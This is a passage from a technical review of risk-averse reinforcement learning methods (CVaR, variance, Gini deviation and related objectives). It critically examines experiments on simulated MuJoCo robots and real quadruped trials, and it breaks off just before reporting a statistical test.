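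In other runs, the agent walked straight into the lava. This takes two steps and loses 1.07 points, whereas waiting out the episode loses 1.40. An agent that hasn't learned to reach the goal therefore gets a higher return from the lava in every episode, and so at every α. Waiting would be better if the lava penalty were more than 1.33 points. The table does not count these runs as failures, so it does not measure safety.

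The experiment supports the basic claim that a risk-averse agent stays away from a danger that random actions make likely. But the agents trained with the same kind of noise throughout. Godbout and colleagues also map the agents' paths but don't report the share of episodes that ended in the lava.

### Penalties for speeding and leaning

*Risk-Averse Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Armengol Urpí, Curi and Krause, 2021) added randomness to the rewards of the deterministic MuJoCo tasks. Its algorithm, O-RAAC, learns only from recorded data. It imitates the recorded actions and adjusts them slightly to raise CVaR at α = 0.1, which it computes from a distributional critic.

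They first tested the risk-averse part on a simulated car, without the restriction to recorded data. The car loses 10 points on every step until it reaches its goal. On each step where it exceeds the speed limit of 1, it also loses 25 points with probability 0.2.

| Training | Steps above the limit | Total steps | CVaR at α = 0.1 | Mean return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk-averse | 0 | 33 | 48.0 | 48.0 |
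| Risk-neutral | 13 | 24 | 15.6 | 79.8 |

The two objectives conflict here. Speeding for 13 steps loses 65 points on average but saves nine steps, worth 90 points, so speeding was the right choice for the risk-neutral car. Staying within the limit was still right for the risk-averse car. Worst-case policy gradients, a risk-averse method that assumes normally distributed returns, also drove above the limit for 13 steps because it overestimated the CVaR of driving fast.

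For the MuJoCo tasks, Armengol Urpí and colleagues used recordings labelled "medium" and "expert", after the skill of the policy that produced them. On each step in the risky range, the robot receives a penalty with probability 0.1:

- HalfCheetah loses 70 points for exceeding 4 m/s in the medium version or 10 m/s in the expert version.
- Walker2d loses 30 points for leaning more than 0.5 radians.
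- Hopper loses 50 points for leaning more than 0.1 radians.

In Walker2d and Hopper, penalties begin at half the angle at which the robot falls, so the robot enters the penalized range before falling. Episodes in these two environments last at most 500 steps, and HalfCheetah's last 200.

O-D4PG is O-RAAC with the mean in place of CVaR, so it is the most direct comparison. BEAR is a different risk-neutral method for recorded data. Each cell below gives the values for O-RAAC, O-D4PG and BEAR, in that order.

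| Task and data | CVaR at α = 0.1 | Mean return | Average steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah, medium | 214 / 66 / 15 | 331 / 341 / 312 | 200 / 200 / 200 |
| HalfCheetah, expert | 595 / 556 / 44 | 1,180 / 1,010 / 557 | 200 / 200 / 200 |
| Walker2d, medium | 751 / 31 / 517 | 1,282 / 308 / 1,318 | 397 / 249 / 468 |
| Walker2d, expert | 1,172 / 773 / 1,017 | 2,006 / 1,870 / 1,783 | 432 / 405 / 463 |
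| Hopper, medium | 1,416 / 1,008 / 1,252 | 1,482 / 1,098 / 1,575 | 499 / 359 / 481 |
| Hopper, expert | 980 / 606 / 852 | 1,385 / 783 / 1,180 | 494 / 268 / 431 |

O-RAAC has the highest CVaR in every row. The lead over O-D4PG on expert HalfCheetah is too small to count, since the standard deviations are 191 and 263 points. (For every method, the reported policy is the one with the best CVaR during training, so the choice of policy favours this measure over the others.)

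A walker or hopper that stays up completes all 500 steps, so episode length gives some indication of falls. O-RAAC's episodes were longer than O-D4PG's in all four cases, which is fairly good evidence that caution delayed or prevented falls. In Armengol Urpí and colleagues' own figures, BEAR lasted longer than O-RAAC on Walker2d with both sets of recordings, contrary to their statement that O-RAAC's episodes are longer than its competitors'.

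The average episode length also sets a minimum for the fall rate. A fall can shorten an episode by at most 500 steps, so an average of 397 means that at least 21 per cent of O-RAAC's medium Walker2d episodes ended in a fall. The minimum for BEAR is 6 per cent. The true rates could be much higher, because a fall at step 450 barely changes the average.

More caution didn't always lengthen episodes. On medium Walker2d, episodes lasted 479 steps with a less cautious version of O-RAAC trained at α = 0.25, compared with 397 at α = 0.1, but the less cautious version's CVaR was only 497. The more cautious policy may have leaned less but fallen more often, which makes sense as a trade-off under a reward that penalizes both.

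A long episode can also mean that the robot hardly moved. On expert Hopper, a version of the algorithm without the imitation component lasted the full 500 steps with a return of 475. Standing still for 500 steps earns a survival bonus of 500, so this hopper probably stood almost motionless.

### Did the penalties need a risk-averse objective?

The MuJoCo penalties are a weaker test of risk aversion than the car. In HalfCheetah, each step over the limit loses 7 points on average, while each extra metre per second earns 1 point. In the medium version, breaking the limit therefore raises the average return only above 11 m/s. A cheetah that averaged 3 m/s without crossing the limit would collect about 600 points in 200 steps, minus a small torque penalty, but no method in the medium test averaged more than 354.

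Leaning is even less worthwhile in Hopper. A step in the risky range lowers the return by 5 points on average, while the best Hopper policies in the table earn about 3 points a step. A policy that maximised the average return would therefore avoid leaning too.

The penalties also recur, so much of their randomness averages out over an episode. A walker that leaned for all 500 steps would lose 1,500 points on average and about 350 more in its worst tenth of episodes, so the mean already includes most of the loss.

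Armengol Urpí and colleagues attribute O-D4PG's results to its ignoring the rare penalties, but an accurate estimate of the mean includes them. The more likely problem is the limited recordings O-D4PG learned from, which may have kept it from finding better actions. Risk-averse training may have helped by giving the penalties more weight, making an imperfect learner less likely to miss them. This would be useful in practice, but a larger penalty in risk-neutral training might have the same effect.

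For these tasks, the time spent in the risky range appears only in graphs. Most of the recorded data lies inside that range, and O-RAAC moved towards the safe side. O-D4PG mostly stayed close to the recordings, except on expert HalfCheetah, where it also moved to the safe side. On expert Hopper, it left the risky range but overshot into postures that are rare in the recordings. Its episodes there averaged only 268 steps, so avoiding the penalised lean did not keep it upright.

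### Regions where only the score is random

Newer benchmarks mark part of the environment as risky and add random noise to the reward there. The noise has a mean of zero, so entering the region costs nothing on average. Luo and colleagues built four tasks of this kind:

- In LunarLander, a spacecraft that lands on the right half of the ground receives one random reward with a standard deviation of 100.
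- In InvertedPendulum, a cart balances a pole, and each step beyond a position of 0.04 adds noise with a standard deviation of 10.
- In HalfCheetah and Ant, each step beyond −3 adds noise with a standard deviation of 50.

They also changed the reward in HalfCheetah and Ant to be the same for running in either direction. A risk-averse robot should therefore run away from the noisy side.

The mixture policy, which combines a risk-neutral policy with an adjustable one, landed on the left more often than a basic risk-neutral policy gradient and ended with a similar return. Its risk-neutral component favored neither side, so the shift to the left came from the risk-averse training. In HalfCheetah and Ant, the mixture policy also moved away from the noise. The plain CVaR gradient ended near the starting point in both tasks. It avoided the risky region only because it had not learned to run, so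 it would have looked perfectly safe if judged by how often it visited that region.

Luo and Delage used similar tasks to compare several ways of training on CVaR, all at α = 0.2. They moved the edge of the pendulum's noisy region to 0.01. The results come from learning curves over ten seeds.

| Method | LunarLander | InvertedPendulum |
|---|---|---|
| Plain CVaR gradient | Slower to reach high returns | Slow to learn, but stays out of the region |
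| Mixture policy | Slightly better than the plain gradient | Faster than the plain gradient, slower than the other methods |
| Return capping | High return, but a lower rate of safe landings than quantile gradients | High return, but does not reliably stay out |
| Quantile gradients | High return, with almost all landings on the safe side | High return, and stays out of the region |

Only the quantile gradients combined high returns with reliable avoidance in both tasks. The return-capping result shows that a policy can have a good average return and still enter the risky region. Granados and Pacheco, who maximise the exponential criterion instead of CVaR, also report risk-averse policies with high returns in risky versions of MuJoCo tasks.

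These tests show whether an algorithm can find and avoid a region where returns vary. Like the other tests that randomise only the reward, they provide weak evidence about falls, because the noise doesn't affect how well the cheetah runs.

The risky region is also unusually easy to recognise, because Luo and colleagues added the robot's horizontal position to its observations in HalfCheetah and Ant. That single number shows whether the robot is in the region. A fall, by contrast, depends on many joint angles and speeds together, so the critic has to learn which combinations are dangerous.

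Avoiding noise can conflict with staying upright. Suppose a pendulum stays balanced for all 300 steps but spends all of them in the noisy region. Its total reward averages 300 points, with a standard deviation of about 173 from the noise, so its CVaR at α = 0.2 is about 58. A pendulum that stays outside the region but always falls after 60 steps has a CVaR of 60, so it scores slightly higher under this objective.

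The noise also leaves the average reward the same in both regions, so a policy can avoid the noisy region without lowering its average return. Even very mild risk aversion should be enough to make it choose the quiet one. A walker usually has to give up speed to reduce its chance of falling, and these benchmarks don't test how an algorithm handles that tradeoff.

Luo and colleagues included one task with a more physical source of risk, a driving game in which a car must follow another without colliding. The randomness comes from the leading car's behaviour. At α = 0.05, the mixture policy had a higher mean return and CVaR than the plain CVaR gradient. A method that could also control the leading car during training did slightly better than the mixture. However, the results are in points, which do not separate collisions from other losses.

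### Moving obstacles and dropped cubes

In *Risk-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Mobile Manipulation*, Groom, Wilson and colleagues (2026) trained the Toyota HSR, a wheeled robot with an arm, on two tasks in simulation. The study includes both randomness in the environment and physical failures. In the navigation task, the robot must reach a target among fixed obstacles and a randomly moving cylinder. A collision brings a penalty and ends the episode, so it is not worthwhile even if the robot was moving quickly towards the target. In the picking task, the robot must lift a cube to a point above a table. The episode ends with a penalty if the base hits something or the cube moves beyond recovery.

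A teacher policy first learns with information that a real robot would lack, such as an exact height map of its surroundings. A student policy then learns to imitate the teacher using images from a depth camera. Both policies take the risk level as an input, so an operator can make the robot more or less cautious without retraining it. During training, the parameter β of the Wang measure varied between −1, which is risk-seeking, and 1, which is risk-averse. For CVaR, α varied between 0.01 and 1.

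Training with CVaR failed on the picking task, but training with the Wang measure succeeded. CVaR alone doesn't explain the failure, because ordinary PPO also failed, while a risk-neutral method with a distributional critic succeeded. Groom and colleagues suspect that distributional critics learn better in general and that CVaR policies are hard to train. The Wang measure still gives some weight to good outcomes, which may help a robot that hasn't yet learned what a successful outcome is.

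For navigation, Groom and colleagues tested each policy in 32 new environments, with 25 runs in each, and repeated the 800 runs at a range of risk levels. They report that the camera-based policies are risk-aware and have better worst-case performance. This is encouraging because the robot could actually collide with the moving cylinder, so the risk is more than randomness in the score. But a bad return can come from either a collision or failing to reach the target in time, and a robot that stays far from the cylinder may collide less often but run out of time more often.

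The picking task has a stronger conflict. Reward accumulates on every step that the cube stays at its target, so a slow grasp loses points even if it is safe. Suppose an episode lasts 300 steps and each step at the target earns 1 point. A fast grasp takes 50 steps and returns 250 points when it succeeds, but one time in twenty it drops the cube and returns −50. A slow grasp takes 250 steps, never drops the cube and always returns 50.

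At β = 1, the most cautious setting in training, the Wang measure raises the probability it assigns to a drop from 0.05 to about 0.26. The fast grasp is still worth about 172 points, far more than the slow one. A robot choosing between these two grasps would pick the fast one at both the neutral and the most cautious settings, and would drop cubes equally often at both. The reward for finishing early would hide its aversion to risk. Evaluators can detect this only by counting drops, collisions and unfinished tasks separately at each risk level.

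## How much average return does lower variance cost?

No policy can have a higher average return than the best risk-neutral policy in the same simulator. Yet many risk-averse policies score higher than the risk-neutral policies they are compared with, because training rarely finds the best policy. The loss in average return from risk aversion is therefore hard to measure, even though it is easy to define. Papers also use "variance" for several kinds of spread, and a risk-averse objective can't reduce all of them.

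### Spread across episodes, steps and seeds

A fixed policy earns different returns in different episodes, and its reward varies from step to step even if every episode is identical. Training runs with the same settings but different random seeds also usually produce policies with different average returns. A risk-averse objective can penalise the spread across episodes or steps, because both are properties of a single policy, but not the spread between seeds, because each run learns only from its own episodes.

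Bjorck, Gomes and Weinberger (2021), in *Is High Variance Unavoidable in RL?*, separate the two sources of error in a published average. With N training runs and M test episodes for each, the variance of the overall average is

(variance between runs + average variance between episodes / M) / N

Suppose the standard deviation of the return is 944 points between runs, which is the figure for Ying and colleagues' PPO policies on Walker2d, and 1,350 points between episodes. With five runs, increasing the number of test episodes per run from 10 to 1,000 only reduces the standard error from 463 points to 423. Error bars across seeds therefore mainly measure how repeatable the training is, and give almost no information about how consistently one robot walks.

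### The exact trade-off

Let J(π) be the mean return of policy π and D(π) a measure of its spread, both in one fixed environment. Let π* be the policy with the highest mean, and π_λ the policy that maximises J − λD for some λ > 0. Then

0 ≤ J(π*) − J(π_λ) ≤ λ [D(π*) − D(π_λ)]

The left inequality follows from the definition of π*, and the right one holds because π_λ scores at least as well as π* on the penalised objective. Penalising spread therefore lowers mean return by at most λ points for each unit of spread removed.

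Raising λ cannot increase the spread D or the mean of the best policy. If π₁ and π₂ are the best policies for two settings λ₁ < λ₂, each scores at least as well as the other under its own setting. Adding the two inequalities gives (λ₂ − λ₁)(D(π₁) − D(π₂)) ≥ 0, so π₂ has no more spread than π₁. Its mean cannot be higher either, because π₂ would then score better than π₁ under λ₁, where π₁ is best. If an experiment shows a larger spread or a higher mean at a higher λ, it did not find the best policies.

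All this assumes that training and testing use the same return. Many algorithms maximise the discounted sum of rewards, while papers report the undiscounted sum. With γ = 0.99, discounting weights a reward at step 500 by less than 1 per cent. One policy can therefore have a slightly lower discounted return than another but a higher undiscounted return.

### Why caution can look free

Imperfect training is one reason a risk-averse policy can have a higher average return than a risk-neutral one. Singh and colleagues' best risk-averse settings had a higher average even without noise, and O-RAAC had a higher average than its risk-neutral version on five of six sets of MuJoCo recordings. These gaps are differences in how well two algorithms learned, so they don't show that risk aversion itself raises average return.

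Experiments can underestimate or overestimate how much average return is lost by reducing variance. In *Risk-averse policy optimization via risk-neutral policy optimization*, Bisi, Santambrogio and colleagues (2022) found that training meant to be risk-neutral settled on slightly cautious solutions in a simple test, probably because noisy returns disturb learning from small batches. They also noticed that risk-averse agents explored too little and sometimes got stuck with poor policies.

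The other reason is a change of environment between training and testing. Motor noise can make a fast gait fall so often that a cautious gait earns a higher average return, as in the earlier comparison of two gaits. The inequality still holds, because the risk-neutral policy was optimal for a different simulator. A risk-neutral policy trained perfectly on the noisy simulator would have an average return at least as high as any cautious policy's.

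The loss in average return is clearest when the risk-averse and risk-neutral policies are each close to their own optimum. In Armengol Urpí and colleagues' car test, keeping to the speed limit reduced the mean return by 40 per cent.

### Penalising the variance of the return

The mean-variance objective subtracts a multiple of the variance from the mean return:

E[R] − λ Var[R]

Suppose one policy always returns 1,000 points, while another returns 1,000 half the time and 2,000 the other half. The second never returns less than the first, but its mean is 1,500 and its variance is 250,000, so the objective (mean minus λ times variance) ranks it below the first for any λ above 0.002.

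The penalty also depends on the units of reward. If a designer doubles every reward, the mean doubles and the variance quadruples, so the same λ penalises variance twice as heavily relative to the mean. Luo, Liu and colleagues (2023) point out in *An Alternative to Variance* that designers can't shrink the rewards to avoid large returns without changing which policy is best.

Estimating the gradient brings a further difficulty. Let ω be the sum of ∇ log π over the actions of one episode. Then

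∇Var[R] = E[R²ω] − 2 E[R] E[Rω]

The last term multiplies two averages. If a program computes both from the same N episodes, it multiplies each episode's return by itself as well as by the others, and its estimate of ∇Var[R] averages

(1 − 1/N) ∇Var[R] − (1/N) ∇E[R²]

With a single episode, only the second part remains, so the penalty raises the mean squared return. The standard fix is double sampling, which uses separate episodes for the two averages. In one test, Luo and colleagues gave this method 30 episodes per update, 15 for each average. The squared return R² remains a problem because a return of 5,000 enters the calculation as 25 million.

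Bisi and colleagues avoid the product altogether. The variance is the smallest value of E[(R − η)²] over all numbers η, so the objective equals

maximum over η of E[R − λ(R − η)²]

For a fixed η, the objective is an ordinary average of an adjusted score, which any risk-neutral algorithm can maximise. ROSA alternates between improving the policy and resetting η to the current mean return. It gives the adjusted score at the end of the episode and adds to the state the reward collected so far and a number that tracks the discounting. The same method covers CVaR and the exponential criterion, with a different score for each.

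The variance penalty also sharply lowers the adjusted scores of good runs. At λ = 0.001, the adjusted score is highest for a run 500 points above the mean, and a run 1,000 points above the mean scores the same as an average one.

### Walkers trained with noisy motors

Bisi and colleagues began with a one-step problem whose true mean-variance frontier is known. The agent picks an action whose reward has a mean m between 0 and 1 and a standard deviation also equal to m, so halving the variance lowers the mean by 29 per cent. They combined ROSA with four risk-neutral algorithms, and all four combinations came very close to the best possible mean-variance score at every λ.

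CVaR, by contrast, is proportional to m when rewards are normally distributed, so the best m jumps from its largest value to zero as α falls below about 0.38. Average return can therefore drop abruptly even if caution increases gradually.

They then trained two robots, Walker and Hopper, in the PyBullet simulator, with episodes of at most 500 steps. Because the physics is deterministic, they added Gaussian noise to every action, with a standard deviation proportional to the size of the action. This is one of the few risk-averse experiments with noise in the motors. Because the noise grows with the action, the robot also has an easy way to be cautious: smaller torques produce smaller errors.

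On Walker, more cautious settings lowered both the variance and the mean return, with either PPO or TRPO. On Hopper, λ = 0.001 and λ = 0.01 both reduced the variance compared with risk-neutral training. But the policy trained at 0.01 was worse than the one at 0.001 on both mean and variance, which can't happen if both policies are optimal. Bisi and colleagues suspect that training hadn't finished after 2 million steps. CVaR was the hardest objective to learn on Walker, where both algorithms had difficulty at the more cautious setting.

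They plot these frontiers from five runs per setting but do not tabulate them. The motors had the same noise in training and evaluation, so the frontiers show the trade-off between average return and variance only under noise the policies were trained with. The frontiers also do not show whether the steadier policies fell less or just earned similar returns at a lower speed.

### Penalising the spread of rewards across steps

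Reward volatility is the variance of the reward on a single step. With r̄ for the average reward per step and the usual discounting of later steps, it is E[(r − r̄)²]. It puts a ceiling on the variance of the return:

Var[R] ≤ reward volatility / (1 − γ)²

This upper limit can be far above the actual variation in return. Suppose a walker averages 5 points a step with a standard deviation of 1, and γ = 0.99. Its discounted return is about 500 points, and the formula gives an upper limit of 100 on the standard deviation of that return. But if the reward varies only with the rhythm of the gait, the return may be almost the same in every episode.

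An advantage of penalizing volatility is that the program can treat the problem as risk-neutral by replacing the reward on each step with r − λ(r − y)², where y is the current estimate of r̄. It can train on this reward immediately instead of waiting for the end of the episode. Bisi and colleagues included volatility in their framework but did not test it because Zhang and colleagues had already tried an equivalent method.

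The new reward can penalize an agent for succeeding. In a maze used by Luo and colleagues, an agent loses 1 point per move, and an untrained agent wanders for 100 moves without finding the goal. At λ = 0.2, a goal reward of 20 becomes a penalty of about 61, which is still better than wandering. A goal reward of 40 becomes a penalty of about 281, so the agent learns to avoid the goal even though the goal reward carries no risk.

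Falls pose a similar problem. If the program counts only the steps before an episode ends, a fall in Walker2d removes later steps from the calculation without adding any low-reward ones, so it barely changes the measured volatility.

In *Algorithms for Reward-based Coherent Risk Measures in Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning*, Bonetti replaces the squared deviation with the mean absolute deviation, E|r − r̄|. The resulting objective, the mean minus λ times this deviation, is coherent for λ up to ½. If the reward in a good outcome of probability p rises by δ, the mean rises by pδ and the deviation by at most 2pδ. With λ ≤ ½, an improvement therefore can't lower the objective, although it can when the penalty is variance or volatility.

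Bonetti also applies CVaR to single-step rewards and proves that

CVaR of the return ≥ CVaR of the step reward / (1 − γ)

Raising the step CVaR raises a lower bound on static CVaR, but may not raise static CVaR itself. For example, a walker whose reward alternates between 3 and 7 points has a step CVaR of about 3 at α = 0.1. With γ = 0.99, this guarantees a return of at least 300, although the actual return is always near 500. In theory, the training rules for both of Bonetti's measures guarantee an improvement at every update. Bonetti tested them on noisy PyBullet versions of Hopper and Walker to see how well they produce different degrees of caution.

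### Gini deviation

The Gini deviation of the return is half the average gap between two independent episodes:

D = ½ E|R₁ − R₂|

The variance is ½ E[(R₁ − R₂)²], so the only difference is the square. If a designer doubles every reward, the Gini deviation doubles along with the mean, and λ keeps its meaning. (The standard deviation is always at least √3 times the Gini deviation. Luo and colleagues print this bound for the variance, where it is false.)

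The objective E[R] − λD is also a weighted average of the quantiles of the return. The u-quantile has the weight

1 + λ(1 − 2u)

At λ = 1 the weight falls steadily from 2 for the worst return to 0 for the best, and the objective equals the expected return of the worse of two episodes. No weight is negative for λ ≤ 1, so the objective is a coherent risk measure and can be interpreted as a worst case, like CVaR. The protection is mild, because the largest weight of 2 corresponds to at most doubling the fall rate. Luo and colleagues used λ = 1.2 in their maze, which gives the best 8 per cent of returns negative weights, so raising those returns again lowers the objective.

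To train on this objective, the program sorts a batch of episodes by return and weights each episode's actions based on the gaps between neighbouring returns. If four episodes return 500, 4,900, 5,000 and 5,100 points, the weights in the Gini part of the update are −2,150, 50, 50 and 0, so nearly all of the correction applies to the 500-point episode.

In the maze, the agent could take a short path through a cell with a random reward or a slightly longer safe path. Raising the goal reward from 20 to 40 made the variance-based methods perform worse, but Gini-trained agents still learned the safe path. On LunarLander with noisy rewards on the right half of the ground, Gini-trained agents landed on the left more often than agents trained with a risk-neutral method and earned a similar return. The four variance-based methods failed to learn a reasonable policy there.

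The table lists the mean and spread results from the continuous-control tests. Point Reacher is a small task in which the random error in each move is as large as the move itself.

| Task | What is random | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Point Reacher | The size of each move | Clear mean-variance frontier with all four algorithms, best with TRPO; the exponential criterion cut variance slightly at an almost constant mean |
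| PyBullet Walker | Actions | Clear mean-variance frontier |
| PyBullet Hopper | Actions | Both cautious settings cut variance, but λ = 0.001 beat λ = 0.01 on both measures |
| InvertedPendulum, HalfCheetah, Swimmer | Rewards in one region | Gini training earned more than methods that penalise return variance, and spent less time in the region |
| HalfCheetah, Swimmer | Rewards, less so further forward | Only Gini training showed a clear tendency to move forward |

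Only the Point Reacher, Walker and Hopper tests measure how much average return a robot loses by being cautious, because in the region tests a robot can avoid the zero-mean noise without lowering its average return. Gini training's higher returns in the region tests show that it learns more reliably than variance-based training.

### Why training runs differ

Bjorck and colleagues studied how much results vary between random seeds on tasks from the DeepMind Control suite, where an agent learns from camera images. They trained a standard risk-neutral agent 40 times on each of five tasks. On the walking task, the agent learned well in most runs, but in a few it failed early and never recovered. These failed runs accounted for most of the variance.

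Unlucky starting conditions were not the cause. Pairs of runs that shared the same initial network and first experience ended with almost uncorrelated scores.

Bjorck and colleagues tested whether the tasks reward only very precise actions. They took ten ordinary trained walking policies and replaced each action with a random one with probability p. The average reward declined gradually as p rose from 0 to 1, and the other tasks gave similar results. But a fall doesn't end the episode in these tasks, so a robot can lose its balance, get up and continue to earn reward. The average over ten policies could also decline gradually even if one of them failed abruptly.

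The actual cause was in the policy network. Its last operation, tanh, squeezes each command into the range from −1 to 1. When the inputs to tanh grow too large, every command is close to −1 or 1 and the gradient is nearly zero. At a command of 0.999, for example, the gradient is only 0.002 of its maximum, so training can barely move the commands away from these extremes.

Bjorck and colleagues rescaled the network's last layer of features to a fixed length, penalised large inputs to tanh and added early training on image features. The table gives the mean score and the standard deviation across 40 seeds.

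| Task | Original agent | Modified agent |
|---|---|---|
| Acrobot | 122 ± 76 | 228 ± 59 |
| Finger turn | 279 ± 221 | 654 ± 183 |
| Hopper | 176 ± 90 | 231 ± 41 |
| Reacher | 678 ± 167 | 893 ± 120 |
| Walker | 769 ± 350 | 964 ± 6 |

The spread between seeds fell and the mean return rose on every task, without any risk measure. With further changes, the average standard deviation over 21 tasks fell to less than a third of the original. Lower variance between seeds therefore need not reduce average return, because much of that variance comes from failed training.

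But the spread can also be small because every run fails. When Bjorck and colleagues raised the original agent's learning rate thirtyfold, all the runs on the walking task failed. The mean score was 25.5, and the standard deviation dropped to 6.4, about the same as the modified agent's.

### Policies on the edge of failure

Two policies can have the same mean return but differ greatly in how close they are to falling. In *Policy Optimization in a Noisy Neighborhood*, Rahn, D'Oro and colleagues (2023) showed this by slightly changing 600 policies from three risk-neutral algorithms. They applied one more training update to each policy and measured the new return, repeating this 1,000 times per policy from the same starting point with different data for each update.

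Some policies kept nearly the same return after every update. Others with a similar mean return had a long lower tail, and up to about 10 per cent of updates cut their return to less than half its most common value. In one pair of Hopper policies with similar returns, the fragile policy ran with a curved gait that was sometimes faster, while the other stayed upright.

Rahn and colleagues compared successful and failing runs from the same starting policy. In Walker2d, the two usually earned reward at almost the same rate until the failing robot made a sudden misstep and its episode ended. In HalfCheetah, the failing robot got stuck in a state with little reward, although it sometimes recovered.

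Static CVaR could not have distinguished between these policies. The simulator and the policies were deterministic and every run began from the same state, so each unmodified policy had only one possible return.

An update to the network changes the robot's commands slightly in many states, and the change is the same whenever a state recurs, so it resembles a badly calibrated motor more than fresh random noise. Rahn and colleagues suggest that policies with a small lower tail may also cope better with unexpected disturbances in use. That is plausible, but updating the network does not test how a policy copes with disturbances in the motors.

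Wang et al. (2023) use chaos theory to explain some failures of this general kind in *Fractal Landscapes in Policy Optimization*. In a chaotic system, small differences between two motions grow exponentially. A gap that doubles every 20 steps grows about 10¹⁵-fold over 1,000 steps, so a tiny change in the policy can alter the return abruptly.

Rahn and colleagues also found that fragile and stable policies from the same training run are often connected by a path without a deep drop in return. They used this finding to move policies to more stable settings at a comparable return, rejecting updates that worsen the lower tail of returns. This kind of stability may therefore require little loss of average return. However, the procedure needs a lot of simulation, because each candidate policy requires many trial updates and a full episode after each.

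In *Moments Matter*, Jabs, Mohan and Lindauer (2026) looked for a method that needs less computation. They gave PPO a distributional critic and subtracted a penalty based on the shape of the predicted returns. One version penalised kurtosis, which is high when extreme outcomes are common, and another penalised skewness, a measure of asymmetry. The table shows the standard deviation of returns after one more update, averaged over ten seeds.

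| Task | PPO | Rejecting bad updates | Distributional critic alone | With kurtosis penalty | With skewness penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 106 | 89 | 94 | 77 | 98 |
| HalfCheetah | 265 | 370 | 313 | 413 | 288 |
| Hopper | 234 | 207 | 234 | 58 | 142 |
| Walker2d | 799 | 643 | 1,246 | 196 | 227 |

Compared with PPO, the kurtosis penalty reduced the spread by 75 per cent on Walker2d and Hopper, with similar final returns. On HalfCheetah it increased the spread by more than half. A distributional critic alone made results on Walker2d much less stable, so learning the whole distribution of returns is not enough to produce a stable policy.

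The kurtosis and skewness penalties both differ from ordinary risk aversion. Kurtosis treats very good and very bad outcomes alike. The printed formula in Jabs and colleagues' paper subtracts skewness, which is negative when the long tail is on the bad side, so the formula raises the score of states with a long tail of bad outcomes.

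## Does the advantage carry over to legged robots?

In small trials on real four-legged robots, which used ramps, hidden obstacles, steps and shoves, risk-averse policies usually failed less often than risk-neutral ones. They also stood still more often when commanded to walk, sometimes in front of a step that a less risk-averse policy could climb. Researchers altered the motors only in simulation, where risk aversion helped when commands arrived late but not when the motors had the wrong strength.

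### A floor that moves with the policy

Zeng and Dixit train the Go2 with a modified form of CPPO, the method that constrains CVaR to be at least b. Their 2,048 simulated robots learn to walk on flat ground in about 15 minutes.

CPPO multiplies the penalty for a bad episode by 1/α, which is 20 at α = 0.05, so a few terrible runs can change the policy a lot in one update. Zeng and Dixit limit this with the kind of clipping that PPO uses for ordinary rewards. (As printed, their limit applies only once an action from a bad episode has become more likely. It doesn't restrict how far an update can make that action less likely, though the training code may differ from the formula.)

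They also avoid waiting for episodes to end, which is slow with thousands of robots in parallel. The program cuts each run after T steps and lets the critic estimate the rest:

r₀ + γr₁ + … + γᵀ⁻¹r_{T−1} + γᵀV(s_T)

V is a mean, so it captures a fall after step T only through the fall's average effect on the return. This narrows the distribution of the shortened returns. If the critic is accurate, the CVaR of these returns is therefore at least as high as the true static CVaR, and a policy can appear to meet the floor when it does not.

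The floor b rises as the policy improves. Each update sets it to 0.3 times the current VaR plus 0.7 times its old value. Once returns level off, b therefore settles at VaR, which CVaR can't reach unless all the returns in the tail are equal. The multiplier μ then rises to its upper limit, so training in effect maximises the mean plus a fixed multiple of CVaR. The method produces policies with different degrees of caution, but none satisfies a stated safety requirement.

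Over ten runs in the training simulator, the method at α = 0.25 learned more slowly than PPO at first but reached a comparable return by the end. The original CPPO was less stable and slower to converge.

### Late commands and wrong gains

Zeng and Dixit then compared PPO with policies trained at α = 0.05, 0.1, 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75. They trained ten policies per setting and ran each in 1,000 parallel simulations under eight altered conditions.

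| Change to the simulator | Result |
|---|---|
| Drifting error in the velocity readings | α = 0.05 has nearly twice PPO's mean and CVaR |
| Joint commands arrive 0.05 seconds late | α = 0.05 has nearly twice PPO's mean and CVaR |
| Rough ground, with height differences up to 10 cm | Smaller α gives a higher mean and CVaR |
| A random shove every 5 seconds | Smaller α gives a higher mean and CVaR |
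| Static friction between 0.3 and 0.7 | α = 0.25 is best |
| Old sensor readings replace new ones with probability 0.6 | α = 0.25 is best |
| Motor gain between 10 and 50 | PPO is best |
| A 20-degree incline | PPO is best |

The paper's abstract claims nearly twice the performance of the baselines in unseen environments, but this holds in only two of the eight conditions.

Delay and gain matter most here because both change how the motors respond to a command. The most cautious policy clearly beat PPO when commands came late, but PPO beat every cautious policy when the gain was wrong. The robustness theorem covers neither change, since both go beyond the training conditions.

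Zeng and Dixit explain PPO's lead by saying that changed gain and the incline are the two conditions closest to training. This is doubtful, because all the training took place on flat ground and, if they drew the test gains uniformly, only one in eight fell within the training range of 22 to 27.

Another possible explanation is that a slower gait reduces the harm from a delay but does much less for a weak motor. During a delay of 0.05 seconds, a joint swinging at 4 radians a second moves 0.2 radians, while one swinging at half that speed moves 0.1 radians. But a joint that has to supply 10 newton-metres to hold up the body sits 0.4 radians from its target at a gain of 25 and a full radian away at a gain of 10, however slowly the robot walks. Nobody has tested this explanation, but it would account for both results.

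The simulations measured returns but not falls, and they were short because Zeng and Dixit reset the robots every 100 time steps. If the simulated policy sends 50 commands a second, as it does on the real robot, each run lasted two seconds. In that time, a robot that was slowly losing its balance may not have fallen, and at most two runs in five can have included a shove.

### The Go2 on a ramp and on hidden cones

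Zeng and Dixit tested three policies on hardware: α = 0.05, α = 0.25 and PPO. The robot walked back and forth on flat ground, crossed an unfamiliar ramp at 0.7 m/s, and walked on artificial grass that hid soft soccer cones 11 cm high. A trial on the grass succeeded if the robot stayed on its feet and followed its commands for 80 seconds.

| Setting | Success, α = 0.05 | Success, α = 0.25 | Success, PPO | Reward per second, α = 0.05 | Reward per second, α = 0.25 | Reward per second, PPO |
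|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat | 100% | 100% | 100% | 1.05 | 1.31 | 1.35 |
| Ramp | 55% | 70% | 30% | 0.95 | 1.32 | 1.18 |
| Grass | 85% | 60% | 55% | 1.01 | 1.14 | 1.09 |

On flat ground, the most cautious policy gave up 22 per cent of PPO's reward rate and took 18 seconds where PPO took 12. The milder setting gave up only 3 per cent. On the ramp, α = 0.25 had both the highest success rate and the highest reward rate, so its caution cost nothing there. (The text credits PPO with the highest reward rate on grass, but the published figures put α = 0.25 slightly ahead, by much less than the spread between trials.)

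Zeng and Dixit report 15 trials for each policy in each setting, but 15 trials can't produce a success rate of 55, 70 or 85 per cent. All the percentages fit 20 trials. On that assumption, a two-sided Fisher test, which gives the probability of a gap at least this large if two policies were equally reliable, yields these values:

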